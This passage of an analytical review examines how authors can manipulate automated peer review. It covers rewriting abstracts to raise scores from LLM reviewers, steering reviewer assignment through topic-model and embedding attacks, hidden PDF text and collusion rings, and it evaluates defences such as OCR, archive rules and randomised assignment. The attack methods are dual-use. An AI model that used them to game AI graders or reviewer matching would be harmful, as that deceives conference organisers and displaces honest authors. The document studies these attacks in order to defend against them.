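The Oxford team tested rewrites on the other model family, on larger models in the same family and with different review instructions. Success rates generally fell, but the average gain among successful rewrites stayed about the same. Li and colleagues read this as evidence that reviewer models are sensitive to broadly similar things.

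The stable gain is weak evidence, because averaging only the significant successes nearly guarantees it. The table extends the earlier example (a standard deviation of 0.7, eight reviews of each version and the same true gain for every paper) to smaller gains:

| True gain | Papers that pass | Average measured gain of those papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41% | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 18% | 0.76 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.72 |

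If the true gain halved on a new reviewer, the success rate would fall by more than half, while the average gain among successes would hardly change. Li and colleagues report this pattern. They also found larger gains when Gemini gave the final scores. The test could produce that difference too, because a gain must be larger to pass when the reviewer is noisier. The Oxford results are therefore compatible with PAA's, and both fit a real effect that shrinks considerably on a new reviewer.

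BITE's low transfer rates are harder to reconcile with the other two, but the way they were measured makes them look lower. Yang and colleagues started from successful attacks, so the rate on the original grader is 100% by definition. Some of those successes were probably lucky and would fail if the same grader scored the answer again. Transfer also requires the score to rise, so an answer can't succeed on a grader that already gave the original the top score. Averaging the change in score over all answers, as Kaneko did over all papers, would allow a fair comparison.

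The kind of edit probably matters too. BITE adds emoji, data fields and other formatting, and its regression suggests that graders differ in how they score some of these features. The abstract searches instead change ordinary prose and how it presents the contribution. In the Oxford tests, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper remained the most successful strategy on other reviewers. This could be because reviewers respond to framing in similar ways or because the new abstracts were better. But if all graders rewarded length as strongly as BITE's regression suggests, its longer answers should have transferred well. They mostly didn't, which is another reason to doubt the regression.

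Differences between the graders can't be the whole explanation. BITE's five graders came from five developers, but PAA's paraphrases raised the scores given by three reviewers that also came from different developers. Separating the remaining causes would require running both kinds of edit on the same texts and graders, with fresh scores and an untuned paraphrase for comparison.

### Keeping the grader secret

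Kaneko concludes that keeping the reviewer's identity secret can weaken an attack but not fully prevent it. PAA's results suggest that an author who tunes on the wrong model loses between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gain. Secrecy also makes self-preference harder to exploit, because the author doesn't know which model should do the rewriting.

The protection is limited because only a few models are likely candidates. An author could tune an abstract on several commercial models at once and keep the version that scores well on all of them. Li and colleagues expect this to improve transfer but haven't tested it. Hiding the review instructions isn't enough either, since some of their rewrites still worked under instructions that the search never used.

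When reviewers use chatbots without permission, neither authors nor organisers know which model will read a paper. The Oxford and PAA results suggest that a rewrite could still help in that case, though less reliably.

When an official system keeps its grading model secret, nobody can interpret its scores and outside researchers can't test the grader. A conference could get most of the benefit of secrecy by withholding the model's name only until it announces its decisions, as long as it uses a different model the following year.

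## Changing which reviewers a topic model assigns

Rewording a paper can also change who reviews it. Reviewer matching depends on how similar a submission is to each reviewer's past papers, not on its quality. An author can therefore make the text more like the past papers of a reviewer they want, or less like those of a reviewer they want to avoid, without making it sound better.

### From word counts to topics

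*The Toronto Paper Matching System* (Charlin and Zemel, 2013) describes TPMS, a system for matching papers with reviewers that many machine learning and computer vision conferences adopted. Zemel was a programme chair of NIPS 2010 (now NeurIPS) and wanted a faster way to assign its papers. TPMS joins all the papers in a reviewer's archive into one document and compares each submission with it.

The version that Charlin and Zemel routinely used works on word counts. Its score is

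s(p, r) = the sum of log f_r(w) over every word w in paper p,

where f_r(w) is the word's share of reviewer r's archive, adjusted so that words the reviewer has never used don't get a share of zero. Changing the wording affects this score directly. If reviewer B uses a word ten times as often as reviewer A, each added copy raises B's score relative to A's by log 10, or about 2.3.

Another version uses Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a common topic model. In LDA, a topic is a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. One topic might give high probabilities to "cipher" and "key", and another to "router" and "packet". LDA models the writing of each word in a document as drawing a topic at random from the document's own mixture of topics, then drawing a word from that topic. Given only the words, the software infers the topics and mixtures that best explain them.

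If θ_p(t) is topic t's share of the paper and θ_r(t) is its share of the reviewer's archive, the score is the dot product

s(p, r) = the sum of θ_p(t) × θ_r(t) over all topics t.

Charlin and Zemel found that LDA with 30 topics ranked much the same reviewers at the top as word counts did. They suggest that topics may filter out an author's writing style. If so, an author would have to change the paper's subject vocabulary to affect the match.

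The software then assigns all the papers at once, within the usual limits on reviewers' workloads. It maximises the sum of s(p, r) × y(p, r), where y(p, r) is 1 if reviewer r gets paper p and 0 if not.

### How six words can swap two reviewers

Suppose a paper contains 100 words that point clearly to one of three topics: 50 to malware, 30 to networks and 20 to cryptography. Its mixture is then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Reviewer A's score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.39. The table shows how three reviewers' scores change when the author adds words about networks.

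| Reviewer | Malware | Networks | Cryptography | Original score | 6 words added | 25 words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.390 | 0.374 | 0.332 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.377 | 0.396 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.350 | 0.364 | 0.400 |

Adding six words is enough to put B ahead of A. But C also works on networks, so C's score rises faster than B's, and C leads after 25 added words. The author could keep C from leading by adding words about malware, but those help A most. B doesn't have the largest share of any topic, so B comes first only when the paper's mixture is in a fairly narrow range.

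Real topic models are harder to manipulate than this example suggests. Most words have some probability under several topics, and a single word has little effect on a long paper's topic mixture. *EvaLDA* (2020), an earlier attack on LDA, replaced 1% of a document's words with similar ones and raised a chosen topic from 10th place to about 7th on average. It also proved that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

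### A search that alternates between word counts and the document

In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) built an attack for choosing reviewers by changing only the submission. TPMS's code isn't public, so they attacked Autobid, an open-source program modelled on it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, used Autobid to help assign reviewers in 2017 and 2018.

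Autobid uses LDA, and Eisenhofer and colleagues write that TPMS does too. But in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) describe TPMS as using word counts weighted by how rare each word is, and Charlin and Zemel's own account also gives word counts as the usual method. The attack's success rates therefore apply to Autobid but may not hold for TPMS.

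The attack first treats the paper as a list of word counts and looks for a list that would produce the desired ranking. To find useful words, it estimates how strongly each word w points to a reviewer r:

Q_r(w) is proportional to the sum of P(w | t) × P(t | r) over all topics t.

Here P(w | t) is the word's probability under topic t, and P(t | r) is the topic's share of the reviewer's archive. The program keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring words for each reviewer. To promote a reviewer, it adds words on that reviewer's list but not on those of competitors ranked nearby. It can also remove words that the competitors share and the wanted reviewer lacks. This is how it deals with the problem of reviewer C in the example.

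The program develops several candidate lists of counts in parallel. For each wanted reviewer, it calculates a penalty of

rank × (1 − score),

so a reviewer who is still far down the ranking counts for more. Candidates with lower total penalties are more likely to survive to the next round. Unwanted reviewers get a similar penalty for staying near the top.

The program then edits the paper's source file to produce the new word counts, but it can rarely match them exactly. A reference added for one word in its title also brings in the authors' names, the rest of the title and the name of the conference. These extra words shift the topic mixture and may help or hurt. The program therefore extracts the text of the edited paper, recalculates the ranking and starts the next search from there, leaving out any words it couldn't change, for instance because they were in a caption.

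Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the attack on targets that needed at most 1,000 word changes. When they allowed every kind of edit, running more than one pass raised the success rate from 77% to 100%.

### Deniable edits and hidden text

Eisenhofer and colleagues sort the edits by how easily an author could deny making them on purpose. The most deniable edits change the visible text. The program can cite more papers, swap words for synonyms, misspell a word so that the software no longer counts it, or have a language model write sentences that contain the wanted words. Honest authors also make typos and cite marginal references, so an author could plausibly call any of these edits an accident or a matter of taste.

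Encoding changes replace a letter with a character from another alphabet that looks the same, so the software no longer recognises the word. This method can only remove words. File-format changes exploit the difference between the text a PDF stores and the text it displays, and they can add or remove any number of words. If someone finds either kind of change, the author has no innocent explanation for it.

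Markwood, Shen and colleagues had already fooled matching software with hidden text in *PDF Mirage* (2017). A PDF stores a code for each character, and a font determines which shape appears on the page. Their fonts draw the wrong shape for some codes, so a person reads the paper's real words while the software extracts a chosen reviewer's keywords. They tested this on a copy of the matching system from INFOCOM, a networking conference. The original system used Latent Semantic Indexing, a different way of reducing word counts to a shorter list of numbers (Li and Hou, *The New Automated IEEE INFOCOM Review Assignment System*).

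Markwood and colleagues trained their copy on 2,094 papers by the 114 committee members of a security conference and tried the attack on 100 other papers. They steered papers to one chosen reviewer and to three at once. The weakness is still common in software that reads PDFs. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested altered fonts on six platforms that let language models read PDFs. Most of the platforms that extracted the stored text got the wrong words.

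### Results at a simulated conference

Eisenhofer and colleagues simulated reviewer assignment for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, with its real committee of 165 people. They gave each reviewer an archive of 20 papers and used 32 accepted papers as submissions. Every paper went to the five reviewers with the highest scores. They tried to bring in a reviewer ranked 6th to 10th, remove one of the top five, or do both. For each aim, they tested 100 combinations of papers and reviewers on each of eight separately trained topic models.

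The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with white-box access to the model and archives, and took a median of seven minutes. It typically changed 704 words to select a reviewer, 1,032 to reject one and 2,059 to swap one for another. The papers averaged 7,649 words, so selecting a reviewer took changes equal to about 9% of the text, and rejecting one took about 13%. Individual attacks changed between 9 and 22,621 words. Rejecting a reviewer is harder than selecting one because a top-five reviewer already shares many topics with the paper and with the reviewers ranked just below.

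These results come from edits to the file format, which let the program change any number of words without altering the visible page. They show how easily an author can manipulate the topic model, but are little evidence of whether a reader would accept the edited text. The attack succeeded far less often when it changed only the visible text.

A simpler method, which sampled words from the wanted reviewer's topics, succeeded 92.2% of the time and needed more than twice as many changes as the search method. Copying words from papers that already matched the reviewer succeeded 91.1% of the time and needed over four times as many changes as the search method.

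Choosing several reviewers quickly becomes expensive:

| Reviewers selected | Success rate | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 571 |
| 2 | 99% | 1,136 |
| 3 | 95% | 1,636 |
| 4 | 92% | 3,145 |
| 5 | 65% | 5,968 |

An author who wants to choose every reviewer on the panel would have to make changes equal to more than three-quarters of an average paper, and would still fail about a third of the time.

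### Attacking without the conference's model

An author usually can't inspect the conference's topic model, but many security conferences publish the names of their committee members, whose papers are easy to find. The author can use those papers to build archives and train a stand-in model.

LDA gives different results each time it is trained, even on the same papers, so a rewrite tuned on one model may fail on another. To make the attack more reliable, Eisenhofer and colleagues tuned each paper on up to eight stand-in models at once, until the attack succeeded on all of them. In this black-box setting, the attack selected a reviewer up to 90% of the time and rejected one up to 81%.

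This required many hidden changes. The median change rose from 1,990 words with one stand-in to 7,556 with eight, about the length of an average paper. An author who makes fewer changes has a lower chance of success.

Knowing exactly which papers were in the archives didn't help. The average success rate was 78.0% when the stand-ins used the same papers as the conference and 82.8% when the two had no papers in common. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that two models trained on the same papers differed about as much as two trained on different papers. A rewrite that still works after retraining will therefore probably also work when the papers change.

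The attack's success still depends partly on luck, because a conference may train its model only once. When Eisenhofer and colleagues tried 100 rewritten papers on eight target systems, 96% reached the wanted reviewer on at least four systems, but only 34% on all eight. Some papers would have reached that reviewer on some systems without any changes. Eisenhofer and colleagues mark those cases in a chart but don't give their number, so the success rates may somewhat overstate the attack's effect.

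### How a real assignment differs

The main simulation ignored conflicts of interest and limits on reviewers' workloads, so no rival submission could take the wanted reviewer. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested competition separately, with 200 to 1,000 other submissions and a limit of ten papers per reviewer. Success fell slightly as submissions increased. An author can compensate by giving the wanted reviewer a bigger lead over other reviewers. Conflicts of interest may help the author, because excluding other reviewers can only raise the wanted one's rank.

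People also help choose the reviewers in many assignments. At ICML 2012, according to Charlin and Zemel, TPMS scores helped assign one reviewer per paper, and area chairs (senior committee members) chose the other two. At ICCV 2013, a computer-vision conference, area chairs suggested reviewers using the TPMS ranking as a guide. An area chair could reject a strange match but might not question a plausible name near the top of the list.

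The attack also started with reviewers who were already close to the cut-off. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose them deliberately, because a paper on analysing software would raise suspicion if it went to a cryptographer. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, see this choice as a limitation. They also object that the committee was small and that authors at machine-learning conferences don't know the committee in advance. Their own attack targets the embedding models that have become more common at those conferences.

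Eisenhofer and colleagues repeated the white-box attack with committees of 100 to 500 people, and it succeeded at least 98% of the time with little change in the number of edited words. Nobody has shown that the topic-model attack works with as many as the 7,900 reviewers in Hsieh and colleagues' work, so the objection about size still applies at that scale.

The attack is easier when the reviewers to be swapped start near the cut-off, and it can still be useful. Human reviewers often disagree about the same paper, so replacing the fifth-ranked reviewer with the seventh could well change the outcome. But the author would need to know which of the two is more lenient, and can't learn that from the paper's text.

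A slightly odd assignment wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated, because matching algorithms also make mistakes when no one manipulates them. Stelmakh and colleagues asked 58 researchers how well qualified they were to review papers they had read, then tested several algorithms against their answers. Even when a researcher reported much more expertise on one paper than another, the algorithms ranked the two in the wrong order 12% to 30% of the time.

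### Reading the page as displayed

The best defence against hidden text is to read the page as displayed rather than the text stored in the PDF. Optical character recognition (OCR) does this by converting an image of the page into text. When Eisenhofer and colleagues replaced Autobid's text extraction with OCR, the encoding and format attacks failed completely. Luo and colleagues also found that their altered fonts did not work on platforms that used OCR.

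OCR took an average of 56 seconds per paper, 400 times as long as the 0.14 seconds for ordinary extraction, but it is still practical for a conference. Processing 30,000 submissions, roughly the number AAAI-26 received, would take about 467 hours of computing, or under five hours if split across a hundred processors.

Markwood and colleagues proposed a way to detect altered fonts without running OCR on the whole paper. Their software draws one image of each character that a font uses and applies OCR to those images, so it reads 100 to 2,000 characters instead of 50,000 to 75,000. If a character's shape doesn't match its stored code, the font is suspect. The method needs a list of legitimate look-alikes to avoid false alarms. It also checks only fonts, so it would miss hidden text attached to a word in an ordinary font.

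Neither method defends against visible changes. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' test, the text-level attacks succeeded just as often with OCR, because the added references and synonyms are visible on the page. They also suggest checking bibliographies against online databases. This would catch an entry with extra words inserted into it, but not a real paper that the author cites only for the words in its title.

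### Making the topic model harder to move

Eisenhofer and colleagues also suggest more robust topic models, whose mixtures would shift less when an author changes some words, but they didn't test any. LDA is already fairly robust compared with neural text classifiers. Changing only a few words can make a neural classifier give a wrong answer, while selecting a reviewer in Autobid typically took hundreds of word changes.

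LDA's instability also gives some protection, because an author who can't see the conference's model needs several stand-in models and thousands of changes. Averaging many topic models to get steadier rankings might improve a conference's matching, but it could also make the rankings easier to predict.

A matching system can be only so robust, because it has to respond to the words that show what a paper is about. An author who adds a paragraph on network security, with genuine references, has made the paper slightly more about network security. A model that ignored the paragraph would also ignore it in an honest paper, where it might be a good reason to choose a network expert. The team told the operators of matching systems about the attack and possible countermeasures. But BIFOLD's *Adversarial Papers* (2023), an announcement from the Berlin research institute where part of the team works,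 says the underlying problem is still unsolved.

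## Changing which reviewers an embedding model assigns

Many machine-learning conferences now match papers to reviewers with embedding models, which usually use only the title and abstract. Adding one sentence and a few keywords can be enough to change the match, especially if the reviewer helps, whereas changing a topic model's match took hundreds of word changes.

### How SPECTER scores a match

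SPECTER, released in 2020, is a neural network that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. It was trained on citations, using examples that each contain three papers, according to *Paper-reviewer affinity modeling for OpenReview*, the documentation for the platform's matching code. The three are a starting paper, a paper it cites, and a paper that the cited one cites but the starting paper doesn't. Training moves the starting paper's numbers closer to those of the paper it cites and further from those of the third paper. The finished model needs only text, so it can produce numbers for a new submission that nobody has cited yet.

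The software compares two papers by cosine similarity. If v_p and v_q are the lists for papers p and q, then

cos(p, q) = (v_p · v_q) / (|v_p| × |v_q|).

Dividing the dot product by the lengths |v_p| and |v_q| makes the similarity depend only on the directions of the lists, so two lists that point the same way have a similarity of 1.

The software computes the submission's similarity to every paper in a reviewer's archive, often their ten most recent, and takes either the mean or the maximum. Suppose a reviewer has four papers whose similarities to the submission are 0.95, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The maximum is 0.95 and the mean is 0.725. If the reviewer removes every paper but the closest one, the mean also becomes 0.95, even though the submission hasn't changed.

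When the score is the maximum similarity, trimming the archive has no effect, but editing the abstract has a larger effect than when the score is the mean. If an edit raises the highest of four similarities by 0.02 and doesn't change the others, the maximum rises by 0.02 and the mean by only 0.005. Hsieh and colleagues say conferences generally prefer the maximum because it has given more accurate scores.

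### The models in use in 2026

OpenReview's guide *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually* strongly recommends combining two newer models, SPECTER2 and SciNCL. The example in *Computing affinity scores and conflicts for large venues* also combines them, averaging the two models' similarity scores for each pair of papers.

SPECTER2 was trained on more papers from more fields than its predecessor, SPECTER. SciNCL's training uses closeness in the whole citation network, because related papers don't always cite each other. The OpenReview team tested a combination of SPECTER2 and SciNCL on the expertise ratings that Stelmakh and colleagues collected from researchers. When a researcher knew one paper's subject much better than another's, the combination ranked the two papers correctly 91% of the time, compared with 85% for SPECTER. When the difference in expertise was small, the combination was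 correct 65% of the time, compared with 57% for SPECTER.

A conference may not run what is recommended. AAAI 2026 took its text scores from OpenReview, but in its second round of assignments, text scores made up 70% of the content score and subject areas made up the other 30%.

Hsieh and colleagues attacked the original SPECTER, which they described in 2025 as still the most widely used model at these conferences. They found similar weaknesses in SPECTER2 in preliminary experiments, but they report no success rates for it or for the combination. It may be harder to find an edit that raises the average of two models' scores, but an author can run the same search on the combination because all of it is public.

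### Collusion rings

A collusion ring is a group of researchers who arrange to review each other's papers and recommend them regardless of quality. Investigators first found such rings in computer architecture and later in machine learning. The obvious way for a member to be assigned a friend's paper is to bid for it, and bids can strongly affect who reviews a paper.

AAAI 2026 raised each content score, a number between 0 and 1, to a power that depended on the reviewer's bid. The power was 1 for no bid and 0.25 for "eager". An eager reviewer with a content score of 0.60 therefore got 0.60^0.25 = 0.88, ahead of a reviewer with 0.85 who hadn't bid. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, have dropped bidding to prevent manipulation. They now depend more on text scores, which organisers had generally assumed to be safe.

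Ring members don't have to know each other beforehand. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in WhatsApp groups, in Telegram channels and on X in which reviewers look for strangers to trade bids and high scores with. Conflict-of-interest rules miss such pairs because they cover existing relationships. The NeurIPS 2026 handbook, for example, counts relatives, doctoral advisers and students, and co-authors from the past three years as conflicts.

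In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, collusion between two people raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 papers by honest authors but changed the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002, so organisers would not have detected it by monitoring average quality.

Xing and Brian argue that repetition sustains such deals. Conferences take place every few months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and the group remembers who kept their promises. Without repetition, a selfish reviewer who had been assigned a partner's paper would break the deal, because writing a dishonest review takes effort and risks punishment, and the partner decides separately how to review the other paper. A partner who expected this wouldn't make the deal.

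### One archived paper and an edited abstract

Hsieh and colleagues assume an author and a reviewer who are already working together and can't or don't use bids. The attack has three steps:

1. The reviewer removes every paper from the archive except the one most similar to the submission.
2. A language model writes five versions of the abstract, each with one added background sentence that links the work to the theme of the reviewer's remaining paper. The author keeps the version with the highest similarity.
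3. A program looks for words in the reviewer's paper that raise the similarity further. It tries each word at the end of the abstract, keeps the best one, and repeats this until it has up to five. The language model works them into the text, and the program then searches for up to five more.

The added theme doesn't have to be central to the submission. In one example, a paper about models that handle both text and images gained a sentence presenting robot navigation as an application. That sentence and the trimmed archive together moved a reviewer who had worked on navigation from 101st place to first.

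Keywords can raise a reviewer's rank even when their meaning changes. In another example, the reviewer's paper used "manifold", "flow" and "discrepancy" as mathematical terms, and the edited abstract used them in their everyday senses. Adding these and several other words moved the reviewer from 101st to third. The words themselves evidently contributed to SPECTER's similarity score, although a human expert would see no connection.

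Hsieh and colleagues also tried a version in which a person checks every change. The person can use up to three added sentences if they fit the paper, chooses among ten versions, and inserts the keywords one by one. This is closer to what a careful author would do, because the other reviewers will also read the abstract.

### How often the attack works

The test used 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023. Hsieh and colleagues picked paper-reviewer pairs in which the reviewer started at a given rank for the paper, then measured how often the attack moved the reviewer into first place, the top three or the top five. Most papers at these conferences get three to six reviewers.

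| Starting rank and method | Pairs | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th, automatic | 100 | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| 101st, automatic | 300 | 74% | 89% | 93% |
| 501st, automatic | 100 | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| 1001st, automatic | 100 | 48% | 63% | 67% |
| 101st, human-guided | 25 | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| 101st, trimmed archive only | 100 | 18% | 33% | 42% |

A smaller sample of 100 automatic attacks from rank 101 gave slightly lower rates of 66%, 84% and 88%.

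Rank 101 is a hard place to start because OpenReview sets the similarity to zero for reviewers ranked below 100th, so such a reviewer would otherwise have had almost no chance of getting the paper. By comparison, Eisenhofer and colleagues' attack on a topic model started with reviewers ranked sixth to tenth.

With human guidance, 23 of 25 pairs reached the top five, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%. Hsieh and colleagues chose these pairs from subjects they knew well enough to judge the edits, as real authors would.

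Reviewers who hold the same rank for different papers can differ in how well their work fits those papers, because some subjects have fewer experts. Among paper-reviewer pairs that started at rank 101, the attack moved the reviewer into the top five for 99% of pairs in the quarter with the highest original similarity and 82% in the quarter with the lowest.

These are changes in rank, and a high rank doesn't guarantee an assignment. Hsieh and colleagues left out workload limits, conflicts of interest and rules about where reviewers live. A highly ranked reviewer could therefore still go to another paper.

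The colluder's advantage in the simulation may also be smaller in practice. Only the colluding reviewer trimmed their archive, so their best match was compared with everyone else's average. At a real conference, honest reviewers also remove old papers that no longer reflect their interests, which raises their scores on current subjects.

The colluding reviewer could also have added publications, since OpenReview lets reviewers do this by entering a title and an abstract. Hsieh and colleagues tested only the removal of genuine papers, but they expect additions to make the attack stronger.

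### Testing a rewrite on last year's reviewers

Machine-learning conferences don't publish the current year's reviewers before the deadline, but many publish the previous year's. Hsieh and colleagues therefore used the same edited abstracts to check where the same reviewers would have ranked among the 6,634 they had collected for NeurIPS 2022. The rank correlations between the two years were 0.62, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.93 across four sets of pairs.

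A strong correlation is unsurprising because the similarity between the abstract and the trimmed archive is the same in both years, and only the competing reviewers change. Anyone can download SPECTER and compute that similarity exactly, whereas with LDA, an author had to rely on stand-in models.

An author can also use last year's reviewer list to decide when to stop editing. In the human-guided attacks, editing ended once the target reviewer ranked first among the 2022 reviewers. Most abstracts needed fewer than ten added keywords, and 92% of the target reviewers still reached the top five in 2023.

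### Archive rules and averaging

Requiring a minimum archive size is an obvious defence because trimming does so much damage. In *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, a short account of the same work, Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah report the success rate for moving a colluding reviewer from rank 101 into the top five. It fell to 19% when the reviewer had to keep ten papers, even with an edited abstract.

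They also compared the mean with the maximum when reviewers kept their whole archives. Editing the abstract brought 32% of reviewers from rank 101 into the top five under the mean and 49% under the maximum. The 19% also comes from full archives under the mean, but those reviewers all had at least ten papers. The reviewers behind the 32% could have fewer, and a mean over fewer papers is easier to move.

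Hsieh and colleagues' conclusion that the maximum is more vulnerable than the mean holds only if reviewers can't trim their archives. The 93% in the table comes from a system that takes the mean and lets the reviewer keep a single paper. Under the maximum, the reviewer gains nothing by trimming, so the attack has to rely on the abstract and reaches 49%. A conference that switched from the maximum to the mean without restricting archives could make the attack much easier.

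A minimum archive size is equally useless without the mean, because the maximum depends only on the closest paper. Conferences therefore need both rules.

Averaging similarity over all of a reviewer's papers can put honest reviewers at a disadvantage. Suppose a reviewer who recently changed fields has two papers on almost exactly the subject of a submission, each with a similarity of 0.95, and eight older papers at 0.60. The mean is 0.67, so this reviewer ranks below a colleague whose ten papers all score 0.70. Removing the eight older papers would correct the match, but the software can't distinguish an honest reviewer who does this from a colluder who removes papers to be assigned a particular submission.

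Many junior reviewers have fewer than ten papers. A conference could require them to keep all of their papers, but their scores would be easier to manipulate than those of senior reviewers.

Organisers can also take the choice away from reviewers. OpenReview's software can limit every archive to the most recent papers or to those after a given date, and it can weight some publications more heavily. A date limit would help the reviewer who changed fields a few years ago, but it would leave some people with short archives, which would bring back part of the problem.

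Hsieh and colleagues reported the weakness to the platform before publishing. They write in the artifact appendix accompanying their code that major conferences now have safeguards against the attack. They don't name the conferences or give the settings, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the safeguards provide.

### Capping the probability of a match

Archive rules make a score harder to manipulate. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, instead limit what a manipulated score can achieve. Their algorithm gives each paper p and reviewer r a probability F(p, r) of a match, and no probability can exceed a cap Q. It chooses the probabilities that maximise

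the sum of s(p, r) × F(p, r) over all papers and reviewers,

subject to three conditions:

- 0 ≤ F(p, r) ≤ Q for every pair.
- For each paper, the probabilities add up to the number of reviews it needs.
- For each reviewer, the probabilities add up to no more than the maximum workload.

When the cap Q is 1, this is the ordinary assignment problem. Organisers can also set a lower cap for a pair they distrust, such as an author and a reviewer who have worked together.

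The conference then turns the probabilities into an assignment. Drawing each pair independently could give one paper six reviewers and another none, so the algorithm adjusts pairs together. It finds a loop of undecided pairs that runs from a reviewer to a paper, on to another reviewer, and so on back to the start. It alternately raises and lowers the probabilities around the loop by the same amount until one of them reaches 0 or 1. A random draw decides which pairs go up and which go down, with odds that keep each pair's overall chance of being assigned equal to F(p, r). The algorithm repeats this until it has settled every pair.

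In the earlier example with two reviewers and two papers, giving the author's paper to reviewer B produced a total of 1.57, and giving it to reviewer A produced 1.40. With a cap of 0.5, each of the four matches has a probability of exactly 0.5, so a coin toss decides between the two assignments. The expected total is 1.485, about 5% below the best. An author who raised A's score to a perfect 1 would still get A only half the time.

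The cap doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds however the author and reviewer cheat, whether through the abstract, the archive, bids or subject keywords. Jecmen and colleagues tested this with simulated bids on ICLR 2018 data. Under ordinary assignment, the reviewer with the eighth-highest text similarity to the target paper never got it without bidding, but always got it with malicious bids. With the cap, the reviewer got it at most half the time.

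Randomisation draws each paper's reviewers from a larger set, so some manipulators whose work fitted a paper poorly had a slightly better chance of being assigned it. Their chances stayed below one in two, and organisers can spot an implausible match more easily.

### What a cap leaves open

A cap of 0.5 on the probability of assignment applies to each pair separately. A colluding pair that tries at two conferences, with a perfect manipulation each time, has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. An author with two partners at one conference also has a 75% chance of getting at least one of them as a reviewer if the two draws are independent, and up to 100% if they aren't.

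Two dishonest reviewers on the same paper are a bigger danger, because they can outvote an honest third. Jecmen and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment with arbitrary limits on such pairs is NP-hard. They found an efficient method for a simpler rule, which divides reviewers into groups and never puts two from the same group on one paper. With random groups of 15 standing in for institutions, the rule reduced match quality no further than the cap already had. The rule would do little against colluding reviewers who met in a chat group and work at different universities.

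Randomisation may also hurt strangers by making broken promises harder to detect. If an author's partner isn't assigned as a reviewer, the author can't tell whether the partner bid and lost the draw or never bid. Xing and Brian consider randomisation the only defence they studied that weakens the enforcement these deals depend on. A reviewer who promised to trim an archive and didn't could also blame the draw. But this is a prediction from their model, and real groups may tolerate more uncertainty than the model assumes.

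### The cost in match quality

How much similarity is lost depends heavily on the cap. With a cap of 0.5, Jecmen and colleagues kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity on the ICLR 2018 data, which has 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a cap of 0.9 and kept 99.5% on the same data with simulated bids added. It kept 99.9% on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers.

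Hsieh and colleagues recommend randomisation partly because it reduces match quality very little. That is true with a cap of 0.9, but a perfect manipulation can then succeed up to nine times out of ten. Organisers who want to halve a cheat's chances must accept a larger loss of match quality. Similarity is only a rough guide to expertise, and none of these experiments measured review quality, so a 9% loss of similarity doesn't mean that reviews get 9% worse.

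A simple cap also tends to leave the favourite reviewers at the cap and give the remainder to a few others. A later method, which Cui and colleagues call perturbed maximisation, spreads the probability more widely. It replaces F in the sum with

f(F) = F − 0.1F².

The first bit of a reviewer's assignment probability counts in full, but each further bit counts for less, down to 80% for the last. If two reviewers with scores of 0.95 and 0.90 compete for one place and both have time to spare, ordinary assignment always picks the one with 0.95. The new formula instead gives that reviewer a probability F at which the next bit of probability counts equally for both reviewers. Solving 0.95 × (1 − 0.2F) = 0.90 × (1 − 0.2(1 − F)) gives F ≈ 0.62.

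A manipulator can still make an assignment certain, or at least as likely as the cap allows, by raising one reviewer's score far enough above the others'. With two reviewers, that score must be about 25% higher than the other's, which is difficult when the alternatives already score 0.80 or more. NeurIPS used this function in 2024 and 2025, according to Cui and colleagues. On their artificial conference, the function combined with the cap of 0.9 kept 98.0% of match quality and gave the average paper about 39 possible reviewers, compared with about five under the cap alone.

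### Randomised assignment at AAAI 2026

AAAI 2026 used an extended version of this method. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how it matched 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers in under 30 minutes. Besides spreading the probabilities, the program rewarded panels whose reviewers came from different regions. It also penalised panels that included past co-authors and pairs of reviewers who had bid on each other's papers.

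| First round of assignments | Ordinary method | AAAI 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible match quality | 100% | 97.2% |
| Pairs of reviewers who bid on and got each other's papers | 950 | 0 |
| Pairs of past co-authors on the same paper | 1,028 | 158 |

In the second round, the program kept 97.6% of match quality and reduced reciprocal pairs from 65 to zero. Many of these pairs were probably innocent, because two people who work on the same subject have good reason to bid on each other's papers. The small loss suggests that the program could usually find other reviewers who were nearly as suitable.

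These figures show that randomised assignment is practical at a very large conference. They are weaker evidence of how well it stops a determined pair, because Cui and colleagues don't state the cap that AAAI used. The penalty for reciprocal pairs depends on bids, so it doesn't affect two people who only edit an abstract and trim an archive. Three people can also avoid it if each reviews the next one's paper in a circle.

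Bids also kept much of their influence. Of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid, more than half received only papers they had bid on. A colluder at AAAI could therefore combine an edited abstract with an eager bid, and only the unstated cap would limit the chance of success.

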